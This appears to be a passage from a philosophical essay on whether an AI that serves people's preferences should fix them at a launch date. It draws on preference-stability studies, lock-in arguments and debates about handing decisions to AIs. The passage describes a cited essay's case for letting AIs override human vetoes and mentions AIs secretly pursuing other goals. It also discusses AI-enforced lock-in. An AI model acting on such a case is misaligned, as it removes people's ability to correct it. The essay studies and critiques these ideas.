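The first row comes from *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, where preferences changed in no consistent direction, so assuming that everyone moves towards comfort care would not have predicted the changes. The second row, from *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, suggests that an AI would do better to rely on a broad aim such as comfort than on a view about living longer. But Murali and colleagues found that across their studies, goals were no more stable than preferences about particular treatments.

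The Dutch figure comes from van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*. The figure is probably too high to apply to most people. Only about 7% of Dutch people have an advance directive, and those people have presumably thought about the subject. The researchers also asked people whether their views had changed, instead of comparing their answers over time. The American students, at least, remembered less change than their questionnaires had recorded.

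Murali and colleagues link changes in what patients want to their health, their mood and how well they understand their prognosis. If a patient starts asking for aggressive treatment because she wrongly thinks it will cure her, her underlying wishes may not have changed. The reviewers also cite a study that asked dying patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it rose and fell with how they felt. An AI that deferred to such a patient's later self would have to choose between her most recent answer and what she wanted over the whole week.

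The reviewers conclude that doctors should prepare patients to decide when the time comes, and rely less on patients' earlier written instructions. That is good advice for patients who will still be able to decide, but it doesn't help when a choice has to be made ten years in advance. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the research on older people has measured changes in their treatment preferences, and that how and why those preferences change is still poorly understood.

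### Who should get the kidney?

*Moral Change or Noise?* tests how changes in people's answers affect an AI that learns from those answers. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many children depended on each patient, how many years of life the transplant would add, how much the patient used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes.

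Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several features in their favour.

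The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Models from sessions further apart tended to be less similar, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

To look for different kinds of change, the researchers split people into four groups at the median on both measures. Some people were classed as unstable partly because half of any sample falls below the median.

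| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | Gradually relied on fewer features |
| Steady answers, shifting models | 49 | Gradually relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unsteady answers, steady models | 55 | Went on using many features, with little change |
| Unsteady answers, shifting models | 153 | Went on using many features, but changed how much each one counted |

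The gradual shift therefore appeared among people whose answers to the repeated pairs were fairly steady. Someone might begin by considering everything about the two patients and end by looking mainly at years of life gained. The last group is harder to interpret because, with only 60 answers to estimate eight weights, a person who often answered at random would seem to have new priorities every time.

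The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Models trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate that was on average 16 percentage points higher for people in the last group than for people in the first. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers had a smaller difference of 5 points but made more errors overall.

For the last group, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as people answered more questions after that session. The decline was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of statistical significance for the second. Random slips at a constant rate would not explain this decline, because they would reduce a model's accuracy equally throughout. Some people's priorities may have been changing, or they may have become more careless during the study. Either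 way, an AI that asked these people once and then relied on their answers would have served them increasingly badly within two weeks.

The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and two weeks is a short time. The study is better evidence of how hard it is to record a moral view than of how such views change over a lifetime.

### Noise, learning and real change

Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients ten times. She picks patient A in four of the first five rounds and patient B in four of the last five. What should an AI conclude?

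If the variation is noise, all ten answers are equally good evidence about one settled preference. They split evenly, so the AI should treat her as roughly indifferent or collect more answers. It shouldn't rely on the latest answers, because they may only show that she was tired.

If her answers changed because she was learning, the later ones are better evidence. Perhaps she had not realised at first how much longer patient B would live, or perhaps she needed practice to work out what she thought. In either case, her early answers were poor guides even to what she wanted at the time, so the AI should give them less weight. This fits the present-preference view, since someone who wants the AI to act on her considered opinion today has reason to let it use what she later learns.

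If she really changed, both sets of answers were accurate when she gave them. She used to give more weight to what favoured patient A and now gives more weight to what favours patient B. Averaging the answers would produce preferences she never held, and treating the change as learning would assume that her later view had been correct all along. This is the only case in which the AI has to decide whether to follow her earlier or later preferences, and more data about her choices won't settle that.

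The researchers point out that choices alone often aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The people who came to use fewer features might have been getting tired or discovering what mattered to them. Repeating a question within minutes helps to identify noise, because few people change their values that quickly. To separate learning from real change, the AI could ask people why they answered differently. If they cited a new fact, that would suggest learning, but "I was wrong before" is weaker evidence because converts say it and so do people who convert back. Deciding which real changes deserve respect then requires a standard like the one the filtering view tries to provide.

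### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

A person might predict her later preferences perfectly and still not understand them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a first child can do both. Paul also imagines someone who is offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say it is wonderful, but they can't convey what it is like, and they are judging it with tastes that changed when they became vampires.

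People often make big decisions by imagining how each option would be for them and choosing the one they would like best. Paul argues that they can't do this rationally with a transformative experience. Someone deciding whether to have a first child, for example, can't yet know what being a parent would be like for them, so they can't judge how much they would value it. Someone buying a lottery ticket, by contrast, knows roughly what the prize would be worth to them and is uncertain only about whether they will win.

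Pettigrew replies that people can treat this value as one more uncertain fact. If six in ten people like Mara come to rate public life at 8 and the rest rate it at −2, her expected rating is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4. Paul thinks people lose something when they base such personal choices on statistics about others instead of their own sense of what the life would be like. That loss matters less for an AI, which would not imagine the life from the inside anyway. It needs a forecast of Mara's ratings and some guidance from her about how to use the forecast.

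Mara can give that guidance without knowing what public life is like. Parents save money for a child's future without knowing what the child will want to spend it on, and people can treat their own later selves the same way. Her λ applies to her later preferences whatever they turn out to be, so she can set it before she knows what they are. Paul herself suggests something similar when she says that people can choose or reject a transformative experience based on a present preference, which is whether they want to discover who they will become.

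It may still be hard for Mara to decide how much to trust a later self whose outlook she can't imagine. She can rely partly on conditions that don't require imagining it, such as that nobody has manipulated her and that her new wishes don't harm anyone. If the choice allows it, she could also try a public post for a year before committing. Her later self's judgment would have limits too, because after ten years in public life she would know what that life is like but not what ten quiet years would have been like.

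People can also have good reasons not to defer to their later selves that don't depend on what the experience is like. Someone may refuse to become a vampire because they don't want to live on other people's blood. They don't need to know how it tastes, and hearing that they would come to love it may only strengthen their refusal. Their future enjoyment would count against refusing only if it mattered regardless of whether they cared about it now, and their inability to imagine the experience can't show that it does.

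## Whether fixing the date stops people's values from developing

How much a fixed reference date freezes people's values depends on what the AI's builder chooses to fix. Wei Dai feared that such a date would let whoever happened to be alive at one moment shape the whole future. An AI that in the year 3000 still consults the people of 2030 does seem to have frozen everyone's values, but a builder can fix more than that or less.

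| What the builder fixes | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | The forest stays for ever | Everything except the forest |
| A procedure for revising values | People vote on the forest every thirty years | Whatever the voters may decide |
| The list of whose preferences count | The AI serves the people alive at launch, as they were then | Whatever those people want left open |

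Suppose today's people rate the forest at 10 and the houses at 0, as before, but give a 12 to letting the people alive in thirty years decide by vote. An AI that serves only today's people will hold the vote, and if the voters prefer houses, it will cut down the forest. If today's people also want later voters to be able to change the voting rules, the AI will allow that too. If today's people had rated the vote at 8, the same AI with the same list would have kept the forest for good.

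The list could even have a single name on it. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that an AI that worked out what he alone would want on reflection would end up doing the same for all of humanity, because that is what he would want. If the name were someone else's, the result might be a dictatorship. A fixed list leaves the future open only if the people on it want it open, and they may disagree about that.

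### When most people would share power and some would not

Someone put this problem to Kosoy, whose proposal lets only the people alive at launch take part in the bargain. Suppose 90% of them want to repeat the bargain as new people come into existence, with the newcomers as full participants. The other 10% will agree only if they keep their own bargaining power in every later round. The majority can't go ahead without them, because Kosoy assumes that everyone dies if the bargain fails. In each round, the people willing to share give some power away, and some of it goes to newcomers who won't share. Those who refuse to share would end up with almost all the power, leading to lock-in despite the majority's wishes.

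The exchange contained no figures beyond the 90 and the 10, so the following model is invented. It treats later selves as new participants, in the spirit of Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. In each round, the sharers pass half their power to newcomers, who again split 90/10 into sharers and holders, while the existing holders pass on nothing. The sharers as a group therefore keep 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 of their power each round, and after n rounds they have 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ of the total.

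| Rounds | Sharers | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| 11 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 12 | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 93.1% |

The holders have more than half of all power after 12 rounds. If only 1% of newcomers were holders, they would still reach that point, but after 118 rounds.

Kosoy replied that the bargain is made only once, so the holders have no later rounds to win. The 10% roughly keep their 10% of the power forever. She wants their agreement, thinks this is an acceptable concession to get it, and wasn't sure any alternative would avoid bigger problems. The objector came to think the worry was probably misplaced. If some way of sharing power with newcomers serves people better, the first bargain should already include it. If the 10% would reject such an arrangement, building it in beforehand would lose their agreement, at least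 if they understood it.

The model supports this. The sharers lose power because they give it away without conditions. If they agree at launch that anyone who receives power from them must share it in turn, the holders stay at 10% in every round. But that condition is itself permanent. Later people could revise almost any value they inherited from the sharers, but not the rule about sharing, even if they found something wrong with it.

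Kosoy would be very concerned about any system that gave majority views more power than her bargain does, because most people might be disgusted by gay sex and want nobody to have it anywhere. She would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her life. Protecting minorities this way helps values develop, since a new value usually starts with a few people whom the rest find odd or disgusting. But the bargain protects only minorities among the people alive at launch. A minority that formed a century later would have to rely on what the original participants wanted for people like them.

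### How long a choice could last

In the past, people who tried to lock in the future eventually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper argues that an institution could use AGI to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

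Such an institution would have to remember its values exactly. It could store whole artificial minds, or digital copies of human ones, and question them about new cases, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. It could also keep many copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

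The institution would also need to keep following those values, though its AIs might change as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI to judge a difficult case, or brief several copies differently and let them debate it. Finally, the institution would have to survive. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could monitor potential rivals closely enough to stop them from arming.

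They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could manage that. They are less sure that the AIs would stay loyal, which depends on someone first working out how to give an AI the intended goals.

Finnveden and colleagues give several examples of goals that an institution could preserve. One is to do whatever a particular group of humans would have wanted, which is very close to an aggregate with a fixed date. Another is to make sure that future decisions are democratic. The same techniques could therefore protect a procedure as well as an outcome, and they think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection.

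It is hard to tell reflection from drift. Suppose the institution's AIs study moral philosophy for a century and come to endorse something that the untouched originals strongly reject. They may have learned something or gone astray. A cautious institution could reset them or, in the extreme case, forbid any reasoning that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues admit that institutions that do pursue philosophy might all reach much the same conclusions, whatever values they started with. If so, the reference date would matter little, as long as people at that date had allowed the inquiry to continue.

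The philosopher William MacAskill takes up their argument in a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes an AGI that enforces a constitution and is reloaded from its original copy to check on its successors, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution means instead of asking the Supreme Court. MacAskill is most interested in how values persist, including values that specify how they should be revised. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

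He also thinks lock-in can begin long before anyone can make it permanent. A world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This is a problem for a builder who hopes to fix the reference date only for a trial period, because the people whose preferences the AI serves during the trial could use its help to extend it.

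Both works use "lock-in" more broadly than I do. For Finnveden and colleagues, a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about it falls sharply. They concede that this covers both a rash decision to impose one person's current ideals and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. Only the rash decision stops values from developing. MacAskill points out that the narrower meaning has a weakness too, since people in power may be able to revise their values but never do it.

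### Leaving the future to a good process

Soares thinks whoever builds the first very powerful AI should use it to prevent disaster, then leave the question of what to do with the future to a process that allows for moral growth. People could take their time over that question once the immediate danger was over. He asks readers to imagine the Romans permanently fixing their morals two thousand years ago. He doesn't want a binding worldwide vote on everything, because that would fix today's opinions just as firmly.

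MacAskill (2025) has a similar aim in *Better Futures*. He argues that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He would rather we reach "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make the big decisions after careful reflection.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that "There is no neutral procedure." The commenter argued that someone has to choose how people will reflect, and that the chooser will influence the result, which is fine as long as nobody pretends otherwise. A defender of Soares replied that the present is good by its own standards because the Romans couldn't lock in theirs, and that the same could be true of the future.

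I think the commenter is right about procedures. If the Romans had taken Soares's advice, they might have handed the future to a permanent debate among free male citizens. That would have been much better than fixing the rules of the arena, since the citizens could have debated those rules and changed them. But slaves would have had no voice in a debate about slavery. So fixing a procedure can do less damage than fixing an outcome, and how much less depends on whether people can use the procedure to change the procedure itself.

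### Would values drift anyway?

Robin Hanson doubts that there is a stable set of human values for an AI to depart from. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, whether or not anyone builds AI.

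Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies the point to the popular argument that powerful AIs will probably want things that have no value for us, because nobody can predict what a trained mind will want later. He replies that this argument would condemn any descendants changed by culture or natural selection. He also thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had understood them, and that progress is partly due to their ignorance. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that artificial descendants should be free to choose what they become.

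If Hanson is right, values will change a great deal in the ordinary human future, so an AI that froze today's values would create a different future. He is less worried than MacAskill that anyone will manage to freeze them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that one AI will suddenly take over, and adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

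In an essay from his series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument. If, without any AI, our descendants' values would drift until they made a world that was worthless to us even after we fully understood it, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer it more. They could do this without fixing today's opinions, by leaving room for whatever moral progress people would endorse on reflection.

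Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone, even a being that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that they exist instead of someone with other values. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not controlled us. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have convinced him that he was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values.

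Carlsmith's argument works only for someone who judges the future by present values, including what those values would become on reflection. Someone who thinks later people's values matter in their own right could accept some drift that we would dislike. Carlsmith isn't wholly comfortable with his conclusion. In a later essay in the series, he finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort about controlling the values of whoever comes next.

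In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses the drift of values over time to argue for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI. Keeping values roughly the same over very long periods would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. If values are going to change anyway, the fact that an AI's values will change too is no special objection to it. It would be better for values to change through careful moral argument than to let whichever values happen to spread best determine the future.

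The essay, also written for Forethought, sets conditions for the transfer. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals, and should test them on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. The AIs should be willing to revise their values in response to good reasons. If the transfer comes early, there should be a legal way for humans to take back control. Humans could also keep the solar system to run as they like, while the AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

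This dilemma leaves out the case where the list of people is fixed but almost everything else is open. The people alive at launch may want later generations to argue, vote and change course, and an AI could serve that wish for a million years while the values people lived by changed completely. The compromise over the solar system is fairly close to this.

The AIs in the essay would also follow moral arguments that people rejected. Bentham's Bulldog counts this as an advantage, since people would probably ignore advice to help wild animals, and compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But the beginner's mistakes would soon show in a lost game, and ethics has no agreed test like that. If there are no moral facts to discover, the AIs would compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Someone would then have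 to decide whose reflection to use and where it should start, which means choosing a reference date again. The AIs may also stop revising their values once they are certain enough, which would lock values in on their authority instead of ours.

### One person's change of mind

Most of these arguments concern new people who replace old ones. Mara will still be alive in ten years, and an AI that follows her launch-day preferences need not stop her from changing. She may come to love public life while the AI keeps arranging a quiet one for her. Her values will have developed, but the AI won't take the new ones into account unless she wanted it to at launch.

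The argument that new values need new people doesn't apply to someone who is already in the bargain. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science usually progresses because older scientists die and newer ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, shutting newcomers out of the bargain could slow moral progress a lot, while fixing the date for people already in it would slow it less. The evidence that death matters so much is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if nobody aged. If medicine did abolish ageing, people changing their minds would become a more important source of new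 values, and ignoring those changes would slow moral progress more.

Carlsmith's defence of steering doesn't apply to Mara either. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Mara does exist, so an AI that kept her from coming to love public life would be doing something to her. Carlsmith's point about gladness does apply to her, because someone who has been manipulated may be glad of it too.

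Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, noted that if change speeds up and lives don't get shorter, people will see more change in a lifetime, and older people will have more conflicts with younger people whose values they dislike. An old man and his granddaughter who are both alive at launch each have a place on the list, so the AI can work out a bargain between them. Mara's younger and older selves share one place, and under the present-preference view her later self gets a say only through λ.

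The objection to repeated bargaining does apply to a single life in one respect. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. The same could happen to a person if people learn to edit their own minds. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short version of MacAskill's argument, describes how a religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain and how people could control the values of their future selves. Suppose that in each decade of a very long life Mara has a 10% chance of adopting a conviction and making it permanent. After seven decades, the chance that she has done so is 52%.

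An AI that followed Mara's preferences as they changed would help her do it. If she had wanted at launch to remain able to change her mind, an AI that kept to her launch-day preferences might refuse or make her wait. Fixing the date would then keep her values open to change, although the AI would be denying the later Mara something she sincerely wanted.
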